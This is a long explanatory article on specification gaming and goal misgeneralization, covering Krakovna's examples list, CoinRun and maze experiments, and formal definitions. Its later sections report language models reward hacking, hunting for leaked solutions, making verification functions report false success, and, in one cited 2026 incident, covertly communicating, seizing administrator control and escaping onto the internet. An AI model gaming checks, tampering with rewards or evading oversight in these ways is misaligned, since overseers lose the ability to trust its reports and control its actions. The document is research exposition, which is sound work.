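# Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization on the AI Alignment Forum: the examples, the experiments and what they show

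## Two ways an AI system can come to pursue the wrong goal

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two ways an AI system can competently pursue something its designers did not want. Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal objective the designers gave the system without achieving what they intended. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system that received correct feedback throughout training stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Researchers developed much of the vocabulary for both on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, and several of the standard examples appeared there.

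Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), a group at the AI company DeepMind, illustrate specification gaming with a student who earns credit for doing well on homework and copies another student's answers instead of learning the material. The grading rule rewards right answers, whether or not the student has learned anything. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the student does every exercise honestly and the teacher marks it correctly. Suppose each worksheet calls only for the method taught that week. The student could learn to pick the method that suits the problem or to use whichever method was taught last, and both habits would earn the same marks all term. On a final exam with mixed problems, a student with the second habit would competently apply the latest method to problems it does not fit.

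### Rewards, policies and new situations

Most of the early examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward function then takes the old state, the action and the new state and returns a real number. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this function as R: S × A × S → ℝ. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions leading to high total reward become more likely. The situations the policy meets after deployment generally differ from those it met in training. Machine learning researchers call this difference distribution shift.

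The reward function shapes the policy only through the situations that come up during training, and the finished agent does not receive it as an instruction. Even if the reward function would score an unfamiliar situation exactly as the designers wish, this has no effect on the agent if the situation never arose while it was learning. Many goals can fit the training data equally well. Which one the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the model and the training method, meaning their tendency to learn one solution rather than another that fits the same data.

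An agent that does badly after a distribution shift may have stopped doing anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues call this a capability generalization failure, and most earlier research on generalization dealt with it. They treat goal misgeneralization separately partly because it is more dangerous. An incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

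Goal misgeneralization can still occur in a system that keeps training. DeepMind's Forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that whenever a system acts, one can treat that moment as the test and all its previous experience as the training. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem can occur in any learning system, not only in reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a large language model that learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt.

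### Three objectives and the gaps between them

A cleaner way to separate the two failures comes from Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and their colleagues, who wrote the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog in 2018. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, brought it to the Forum's readers; Vika is the username of Victoria Krakovna, who also compiled the list of specification gaming examples. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, took over the scheme, which distinguishes three objectives:

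- The ideal objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone could write it down in full.
- The design objective is what they do write down, such as a reward function.
- The revealed objective is the goal that the system's behavior shows.

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series for non-specialists from a Georgetown University research center, distinguishes the same three levels and uses language models to show how much the design can differ from the ideal. Developers want a language model to respond sensibly to any text prompt, but the objective they specify is to predict the next word in a text. CSET describes this objective as a powerful but far from perfect proxy.

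Specification gaming can occur when the design objective differs from the ideal objective. The boat-racing agent on Krakovna's list was rewarded for its score, so it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralization, the revealed objective differs from the design objective. The usual example is an agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.

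Almost every written objective falls short of what its author wants, so it counts as gaming only when the system's behavior satisfies the flawed objective at the expense of the intended result. Behavior can also depart from the design objective through incompetence, in which case it hardly reveals a goal. It makes sense to ask which goal the system is pursuing only when it still acts capably. Both problems can occur in the same system. A designer can write a poor reward function, and the agent can then learn something that departs even from that.

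In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues give a practical test for telling the two apart, which is to score the faulty behavior with the reward function used in training. An agent that games its specification scores highly because the fault lies in what the function rewards, so the boat that circles for points collects plenty of them. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly because it is pursuing something else, and the CoinRun agent gets no reward on the runs where it misses the coin. A low score alone does not establish misgeneralization, since other outcomes can also produce one.

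| Outcome in a new situation | Acts competently | Score on the training reward | Achieves what the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | High | Yes |
| Specification gaming | Yes | High | No |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Low | No |
| Capability generalization failure | No | Low | No |

The result of the test helps designers choose a fix. If the agent scores highly while doing the wrong thing, they can look for a better reward function. If it scores poorly, the reward function may already have been right, in which case rewriting it won't help. In that case, Langosco and colleagues suggest training in more varied situations, or using a model and training method with a different inductive bias.

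How well the test works depends on access to the reward. In a video game, anyone can compute the score of any episode. When the reward comes from human judgments, an investigator has to ask how the judges would have rated an answer they never saw, and *More examples of goal misgeneralization* predicts that such questions will get harder as systems grow more complicated. Langosco and colleagues note that a designer may write down a proxy that gives good results in training and fails elsewhere. The resulting agent could behave just like one that had misgeneralized a correct reward, so an observer would need the reward function to tell them apart.

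### Outer alignment, inner alignment and mesa-optimization

Forum posts usually call the two problems outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the task of writing an objective that captures what the designers want, and specification gaming is the typical result of failing at it. Inner alignment is the task of getting the trained system to pursue that objective, and goal misgeneralization is a failure at that task. *Goal Misgeneralization* relates the two terms to the three objectives in this way. The word "inner" originally had a narrower meaning, though, which caused a good deal of confusion.

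The term "inner alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and co-authors. They considered the possibility that training might produce a system that itself searches through possible actions or plans and picks the one that does best by some internal criterion. They called this mesa-optimization and the criterion the mesa-objective. Inner alignment, in their sense, meant a match between the mesa-objective and the objective used in training. Other writers soon applied the term to any trained system that competently did the wrong thing in a new situation, whether or not it ran such a search.

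Neither failure requires mesa-optimization. Specification gaming is defined by a specification, a behavior and an outcome, whatever the system's inner workings. *Goal Misgeneralization* and Langosco and colleagues both state that goal misgeneralization does not require a learned search process. A policy made of reflexes, such as jumping at obstacles and otherwise moving right, would run past the coin just as a planner aiming for the end of the level would. Langosco and colleagues therefore say that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization, but they allow that under a broad enough definition, misaligned mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization might be the same thing.

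Conversely, a system with an internal search could have exactly the right objective but pursue it by unacceptable means. For instance, a prediction system could make its forecasts come true by influencing events.

Some Forum writers reject the outer-inner division as a strategy for building safe systems. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that nobody needs a grading procedure that is robust in every situation, or an agent aligned precisely and exclusively to such a procedure, and that demanding both may be harder than the original task. This objection doesn't undermine the two failures as descriptions of what goes wrong, and it gives no reason to doubt the cases.

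### How "objective robustness failure" became "goal misgeneralization"

People wrote about this kind of worry under several names before anyone had run an experiment. From 2016 onward, they publicly discussed "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers", and a 2018 DeepMind paper used "reward-result gap" for a mismatch between the objective rewarded in training and the one the trained model seems to pursue. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger used "inner alignment" only for mesa-optimizers and "objective robustness" for the broader property of keeping the right objective in unfamiliar situations.

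jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021) reported the CoinRun results in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, using the wider term "objective robustness failure" instead of "inner misalignment". A companion post on terminology explained that many readers would connect "inner misalignment" with mesa-optimization, and the group did not want anyone to think it had produced the first example of mesa-optimization.

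The companion post also described two ways of dividing up the alignment problem. One centers on objectives. The first question is whether the training objective would lead to good behavior if a system optimized it perfectly in every possible situation, and the second is whether the trained system has adopted that objective. The other approach, which the post attributes to Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's work on goal misgeneralization, centers on generalization. Here an objective counts as outer aligned if it produces the wanted behavior in the training situations, and the remaining question is how the system will behave elsewhere. The practical argument for this view is that developers can only check behavior in situations they have, and the scores an objective would assign to other situations don't affect the system that training produces.

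Shah's approach also avoids a difficulty with the idea of a behavioral objective, the goal that a system's behavior appears to pursue. If an observer infers the goal from everything the system does, and treats all of it as deliberate, then no system ever fails at its own goal. If the observer discounts some of the behavior as error, someone has to decide what counts as an error and what counts as an odd preference. One could even say that the CoinRun agent lacked the capability to find coins. The group thought it more natural to say that the agent had a robust ability to get through levels and a mistaken objective, but conceded that failures lie on a spectrum between lost capabilities and wrong goals. This weakens any claim to a sharp technical boundary, but it matters less for the clear cases, where an agent avoids every obstacle on its way to the wrong place.

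The companion post concluded that its own terms were unsatisfactory and invited the Forum to settle on better ones. Shah proposed "goal misgeneralization", and Langosco and colleagues adopted it for the 2022 conference version of their paper, saying they wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. The new term places the fault in what the system learned from a sound objective, while the older phrase could suggest that the designers had written a fragile one.

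### The Forum and the order of publication

The Forum opened on October 29, 2018, after two months of open beta. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) presented it as a hub for technical alignment research, built by the team behind LessWrong, an older and more open discussion site. The two sites share a codebase and a database, according to the Forum's 2021 guide for users, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Only some 50 to 100 members could post on the Forum without review. Everyone else could publish on LessWrong, where Forum members or administrators might promote a post, or, from August 2021, submit work to the Forum directly. The CoinRun post was promoted from LessWrong, and Hubinger, under the username evhub, left a moderation note recording the transfer. This selection shows that established researchers found a post worth seeing, but it is a weaker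 check than the refereeing that the CoinRun paper later went through at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

Krakovna's list appeared in April 2018, before the Forum existed. DeepMind published its essay on specification gaming on April 21, 2020, and the Forum version, *Specification gaming* (2020), followed on May 6. The CoinRun post and its companion on terminology are both dated June 23, 2021. DeepMind's researchers released *Goal Misgeneralization* on October 4, 2022 and a blog post about it three days later. The accompanying Forum post is *More examples of goal misgeneralization*.

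## Collected cases: Krakovna's list and the DeepMind essay

Krakovna compiled her list because reports of AI systems gaming their objectives were scattered across several earlier collections. She announced it in April 2018 in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The list merged those of the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. It also drew on a 2018 paper by Joel Lehman and colleagues about surprises in digital evolution, where programs or simulated creatures compete and the best scorers reproduce. Anyone can propose a case through a public form. Krakovna then edits the description and includes the case if the behavior is clearly a hack, rather than just a surprising or mediocre solution. She later estimated that the work had taken her about ten hours.

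The list began with 30 entries, and contributors had added 20 more by the time Krakovna wrote a review of the post. DeepMind's essay *Specification gaming* put the number at around 60 in April 2020. Krakovna spoke of more than 70 in an undated interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI (*Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*).

A public copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, holds 62 entries, the newest from 2021. About 25 of them come from evolutionary algorithms, and only one concerns a language model. Many entries cite published papers, but others cite YouTube videos, and one cites a tweet by someone who rewarded a Roomba vacuum cleaner for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no rear bumpers. Another entry describes overpowered weapons in a commercial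 video game, apparently caused by a networking fault. It hardly meets Krakovna's criterion, because it names no objective that the game's AI was satisfying.

### Five cases and their causes

The boat race, which Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, went wrong because of reward shaping. When an agent would rarely reach the final goal by chance, designers give it small rewards along the way. The boat kept circling because it got such rewards for hitting green blocks along the track.

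An example with invented numbers shows why circling won. Suppose finishing is worth 100 points and each of the course's six blocks is worth 10, so a boat that hits every block and finishes collects 160. Suppose also that the third, fourth and fifth blocks lie on a loop and reappear after each pass, and that the boat has time for 20 laps of it. A boat that hits the first two blocks and then circles collects 20 points plus 30 on each lap, for a total of 620.

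The remedy is to pay for progress and charge for losing it. Potential-based shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′ it adds this amount to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the agent scales down later rewards. In the invented race, suppose the potential is 10 points for each block the boat is past the start, and γ is 1. The boat now earns 30 points by driving from the second block to the fifth and loses 30 by returning to the second. After 20 laps, the circling boat has only the 20 points it earned by first reaching the second block, while a boat that finishes still gets 160.

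The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. A loop that returns to its starting state therefore yields (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀), which cannot be positive if the potentials are never negative. Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out the theory in a 1999 paper, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The list takes one of its cases from that paper, in which a soccer robot given a shaping reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In another entry, from 1998, a bicycle agent rode in circles around a goal because its designers had rewarded it for moving toward the goal without a matching penalty for moving away.

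The Lego case comes from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues. A robot arm had to stack a red brick on a blue one, and part of its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. A reader of the essay asked why it hadn't put the upturned brick on top of the blue one, which would have raised that face further. Krakovna answered that the essay's wording had misled him. The arm received a fixed reward once the bottom face was above 3 centimeters, so extra height earned no more reward, and flipping the brick was the easy way to reach that threshold. *Specification gaming* suggests that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, conditions that are easy to leave out because they are so obvious to a person.

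Designers can avoid writing out such conditions by letting people judge the results. In a system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, a reward model learned to predict human judgments and supplied the reward. A simulated hand learning to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, which looked to the evaluator like a successful grasp. Training strengthened whatever movement earned approval, so the behavior required no intention to deceive. A learned reward can also fail without human error. In a 2019 robot experiment on the list, a classifier put the probability of success at 1.0 while the object was still off its target, because the arm had moved in an unusual way that was missing from the classifier's examples of failure.

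The walking robot, from a 2019 video by the YouTuber Code Bullet, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The physics simulator allowed one leg to pass into the other, which produced a force that no real robot could use. According to DeepMind's essay, such cases may seem irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs, but they arise because the designer made a false assumption about the environment, and real tasks rest on similar assumptions. For example, the designers of a traffic system might assume that the routing software has no security holes, probably without ever having thought about it.

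In 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained an agent that found a bug in the Atari game Qbert. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game failed to advance to the second round, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit. Krakovna used this case and the boat race to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. She classed the boat's behavior as gaming because the score function worked as written but measured racing poorly, and the Qbert agent's as tampering because it exploited a fault in the implementation. The DeepMind essay would not count the Qbert case as tampering, because it treated simulator bugs as mistaken assumptions and kept "reward tampering" for agents that manipulate the objective itself, whether that is a function stored on a computer or a person's preference.

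### Can designers just close the loopholes?

Krakovna noticed that people who hear a single example often reply that one could simply close that loophole. She found this reply much harder to sustain against 50 examples because, she wrote, any one loophole can look obvious in hindsight, but 50 are much less obvious.

The list is a good argument against the idea that a careful designer would have foreseen the problem. The entries come from dozens of separate projects, many of them run by specialists, and each project missed something. The list is a weaker argument against patching, because 50 loopholes in 50 projects are compatible with each project needing only one repair. Showing that repairs don't work would require several rounds of them in the same system, which few entries describe.

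The best example comes from 2001 work on digital organisms by Wilke and colleagues. A researcher wanted to limit how fast the organisms replicated, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and replicate more slowly there. He then randomized the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some of them passed. This is much closer to what Krakovna needed, but it is only one case. Patching also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and the list can contain only exploits that somebody noticed.

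The list cannot show how often specification gaming happens, because nobody recorded the training runs in which an agent did what its designers wanted. Contributors send in cases that strike them, and Krakovna attributed the list's popularity partly to the fun of reading about AI cheating. A dull exploit that raised a score by 2 percent would probably never be submitted. The list's growth from 30 entries to more than 70 doesn't show that gaming became more common either, since the number depends on how many people submit cases. The list does establish that gaming happens in many kinds of system. One reader valued it for this, having previously had to improvise examples in conversation without being sure that they had really happened.

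Krakovna told AI Impacts that she considers the evidence for specification gaming strong, counting both the examples and similar behavior in human institutions. She said her overall view of AI risk rests about 60 percent on conceptual arguments and 40 percent on empirical examples.

### Objections to the DeepMind essay

*Specification gaming* treats whether a loophole is good or bad as dependent on what the researcher wants. Researchers who use Atari games to test learning algorithms want a high score by any route, so finding a loophole is a good sign. It is a problem for people who want bricks stacked. Krakovna and her co-authors place the flipped brick on the same spectrum as Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which surprised human experts. They admit that they have no objective way to divide this spectrum. They also expect specification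 to matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

The essay ends with three challenges: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the environment, and preventing reward tampering. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that most of the essay was already obvious to LessWrong's readers, though he thought it would be superb for an undergraduate class. He also doubted that the three challenges were a natural way to divide the problem, asking why designers who could capture the human concept faithfully would need to worry about the other two.

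Krakovna replied that the essay was an introduction for machine learning researchers and that she and her colleagues had not meant to offer new concepts or a principled breakdown. But she defended the division. She argued that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would have to run on a computer in some environment, so its designers could still make false assumptions about that environment or leave the function open to tampering. This answers Wentworth's question, but the causes overlap more than the essay's layout suggests. The essay's main example of an incomplete outcome, the Lego reward, was also a shaping reward, as Krakovna's correction makes clear.

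Koen Holtman, another safety researcher, asked what readers of the essay were supposed to do. He thought safety researchers could take up reward design and the prevention of tampering, but researchers who design reinforcement learning algorithms would find a diagram in which specification gaming is "valid" from their side and might conclude that they had nothing to contribute. Participants at an online meeting discussed this and settled on one piece of advice for algorithm designers, which was to talk to safety researchers before deploying a system in the real world. Krakovna agreed that the essay needed a clearer call to action. She suggested that algorithm designers should be aware of the problem now and look for general solutions rather than ad hoc ones once they can deploy advanced systems. Holtman's reading was a little harsh, since the essay does raise a question about algorithms, which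 is whether agents could be designed to correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them. The essay doesn't develop the question further.

### How often language models game their tasks

Krakovna told AI Impacts that with language models it can be a judgment call whether an example shows gaming or a lack of ability. Several research groups have since run tests that make this easier to judge and measure how often gaming occurs, which a list of examples can't show. These groups mostly call the behavior reward hacking, even when the model they test has finished training and no longer receives any reward.

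*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a model handles customer service and must give each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for belligerent customers than for friendly ones, so that omissions unrelated to the customer's tone would cancel out. In another, the model cannot fill its sales quota with valid sales, and logging an invalid sale to reach the quota counts as gaming. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least.

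The same team compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. Averaged over the models, the increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Telling models not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming but did not eliminate it, and in practice a developer would seldom know which exploit to name.

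Absolute rates of reward hacking vary widely between tests. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tools, the rate ran from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9 percent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode. Because the tests differ, the gap between the Claude figures is weak evidence of a change between model generations. Thaman also found that models which behave well on standard tasks may start to hack on harder variants.

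The results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much the conditions matter. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult programming tasks from three large open-source projects and ran each task three times per model. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked the network, so no model could find the official solution. Nearly all of them looked for it anyway, often after an honest attempt had stalled, and some went on to search the rest of the machine. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action, in a task about a faulty build system, was one that Gui considers ordinary engineering. But Rogero reports that when the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by a version of the same model on a public benchmark, the auditor judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had been retrieved rather than worked out.

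The two figures measure different things. Gui counted deliberate searches in a sealed environment and treated it as honest when a model remembered a fix from its training or came across one while browsing the project's history. Cursor's auditor looked at where successful answers came from. Gui's experiment also bears on the argument about loopholes, because closing the leaks kept the models from getting the answers but did not stop most of them from trying. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers, which is plausible, but Gui did not observe that training.

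Researchers disagree about whether more capable models game more. *EvilGenie*, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, found less gaming among Anthropic's more capable reasoning models but could not rule out that the gaming had moved to harder tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from small parsers to an operating system kernel. It measured gaming as the gap between an agent's scores on visible tests, which check features one at a time, and on hidden tests, which combine them. Smaller models had larger gaps, but this may partly reflect competence, since a weak programmer working honestly could also produce such a gap.

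The UK AI Security Institute found no clear trend in either direction. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried at least sometimes to break the rules. The institute used an AI monitor that may miss cases, so it treats its counts as lower bounds. When staff later asked the models about what they had done, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

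### Has any system gained control of its reward?

In her review, Krakovna wrote that there was no real example of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because the agents of the time had too few actions available. But her own list already included a borderline case, which Westley Weimer reported in 2013. GenProg, an evolutionary program for repairing software, was scored by a test that compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the two matched. The case is borderline because GenProg changed part of what determined its score but could not set the score as it liked.

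Language models that write and run code have far more actions available. Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, from a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues. One model planned to make a verification function report success regardless of the facts. This is tampering in the essay's sense, because the function is part of how the reward is computed. In one of AISI's evaluations, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, and no training reward was at stake because this was a test.

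The most serious incident in Rogero's survey happened during training at OpenAI in 2026. For more than two months, models exploited an internal software management system, first passing messages to one another and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests. Krakovna's explanation about limited actions no longer holds. Her narrower statement holds up better, because Rogero describes models controlling a system that training relied on but does not report that any model set its own reward.

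## Controlled experiments: CoinRun and other game environments

To find out what causes goal misgeneralization, researchers need a task whose reward they know is correct, and they need to change one thing about the task at a time. A group at the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a program that forms teams for safety research projects, built four such tasks from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. jbkjr and Langosco hoped the results would do for this problem what the boat race had done for reward specification. The 2022 conference paper kept the four tasks and added a formal definition and another maze experiment.

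### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Karl Cobbe and colleagues measured how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

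Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, each with the coin at the right-hand end, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often missing the coin, because reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training. Their conference slides distinguish this behavior from a capability failure, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

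The group next trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Doing so in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. Adam Shimi, commenting on the Forum post, read the graph as showing a drop to about a third. The reduction is good evidence that the lack of variety in the coin's position caused the failure, and a list of cases could not have supplied it. Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. Shimi suggested that these agents might have learned that running right was not enough but weren't yet competent at anything more complicated.

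Even an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them by accident. To measure how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often the agent hit it anyway. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so they were not wholly indifferent to it.

By contrast, in DeepMind's replication in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not they could see the coin. The replication used a different algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results of ten training runs. Whether agents keep any interest in the coin may therefore depend on the training setup. In both experiments, though, the agents mostly ran to the end of the level.

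The DeepMind researchers also tested a smaller variation in coin placement. When they placed training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, the resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level.

### Mazes, colors and keys

In the first maze experiment, based on an idea of Hubinger's, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region of the corner during training, and widened that region from size 1 to size 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

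Modest variety thus helped much less here than in CoinRun. This is likely because a mouse heading for the corner still ends up close to the cheese when the region is small, so the habit keeps earning reward. By contrast, a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin usually gets no reward.

In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random positions, so it could not learn to go to a fixed location. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n=102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

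In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where this preference came from. They noticed that when the game shrank its picture to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent sees, lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

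Computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow object through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will go for a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the apparent preference for color or shape came largely from an arbitrary choice of channel, which could change with the seed. This explanation is incomplete, because on black backgrounds an agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

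Brown and Young (2026) later got the opposite result in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach objects in 12 combinations of color and shape and found that shape usually guided the agents more than color did. The 89 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that networks in general favor color. It does show that when training leaves the goal ambiguous, an agent will still favor one of the possible goals, and the designer may not be able to predict which.

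In the last of the four tasks, Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward. Shimi wondered whether the agent had instead learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Both goals would produce much of the same behavior, so the learned goal can remain uncertain even when the failure is clear.

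### The actor and the critic

The agents in all four tasks learned through an algorithm that trains two connected parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. The critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's choices training strengthens, but the finished agent doesn't use them when it acts.

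To check whether the CoinRun critic valued the coin, Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable to see whether the actor was heading for the wall or just moving right. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

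The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. This makes it harder to say that the system learned a single goal. It also suggests that correcting the critic might not be enough, because the actor could still learn something else from a corrected critic.

The 2021 post had also examined a network's internals, using tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Jacob Hilton and colleagues. In the ordinary game, that study's CoinRun network seemed to attach value to the coin. When the 2021 group applied the tools to levels where the coin had been moved, most of this value disappeared.

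Hilton commented that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but raised several problems with this analysis:

- The network had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so more had changed than the coin's position.
- The group had used the altered levels both to select which internal features to examine and to measure their value. A coin feature might still have had some value but been too weak to be selected.
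- A drop in value could mean that the network detected the coin less strongly, or that the coin mattered less to the critic once detected.
- The tools illustrate each feature with its most extreme examples, which can make a feature look more concerned with coins than it is.

These points weaken the claim about what the network represents. They don't affect the 950-image comparison or the permeable wall, which depend only on the system's outputs.

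### A formal definition

"Acts competently toward the wrong goal" leaves a good deal to the observer's judgment. Langosco and colleagues tried to make it precise with a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues had published in 2018. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One explanation is that an agent was pursuing some objective R, and the other is that a device was following some fixed rule d without any objective:

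p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are the prior probabilities of each objective R and each rule d, before anyone sees the behavior. Each sum is the average probability of the trajectory under one kind of explanation. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). The observer can then infer which objectives are most likely, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

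The researchers tried the definition on a 20 by 20 grid in which each possible objective was to reach a particular square. A device could observe only the type of cell in front of it. They generated the trajectories by rule instead of training agents. To simulate capability failure, they used a policy that moved at random until it reached the one path it could follow.

For this last policy, the paper gives −log p_agt(τ) as 72 and −log p_dev(τ) as 69. If both explanations are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the policy is an agent is

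e⁻⁷² / (e⁻⁷² + e⁻⁶⁹) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

The paper gives 0.0674. Rounding can explain the gap, because unrounded values about 2.63 apart would produce that figure, and values such as 71.6 and 69.0 round to 72 and 69. With either figure, the method correctly favors the device. For the misgeneralizing policy, the two values are 14.1 and 30, so the method classifies it as an agent with near certainty.

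Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is hard to use in practice. Sensible priors over objectives are difficult to choose, and the calculations soon become intractable in large environments. The division into agents and devices also fits some cases badly, such as systems of several agents. The group did the calculations only for the grid, so they did not use the definition to determine whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing a goal or merely following reflexes.

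### Did the agent learn the wrong goal?

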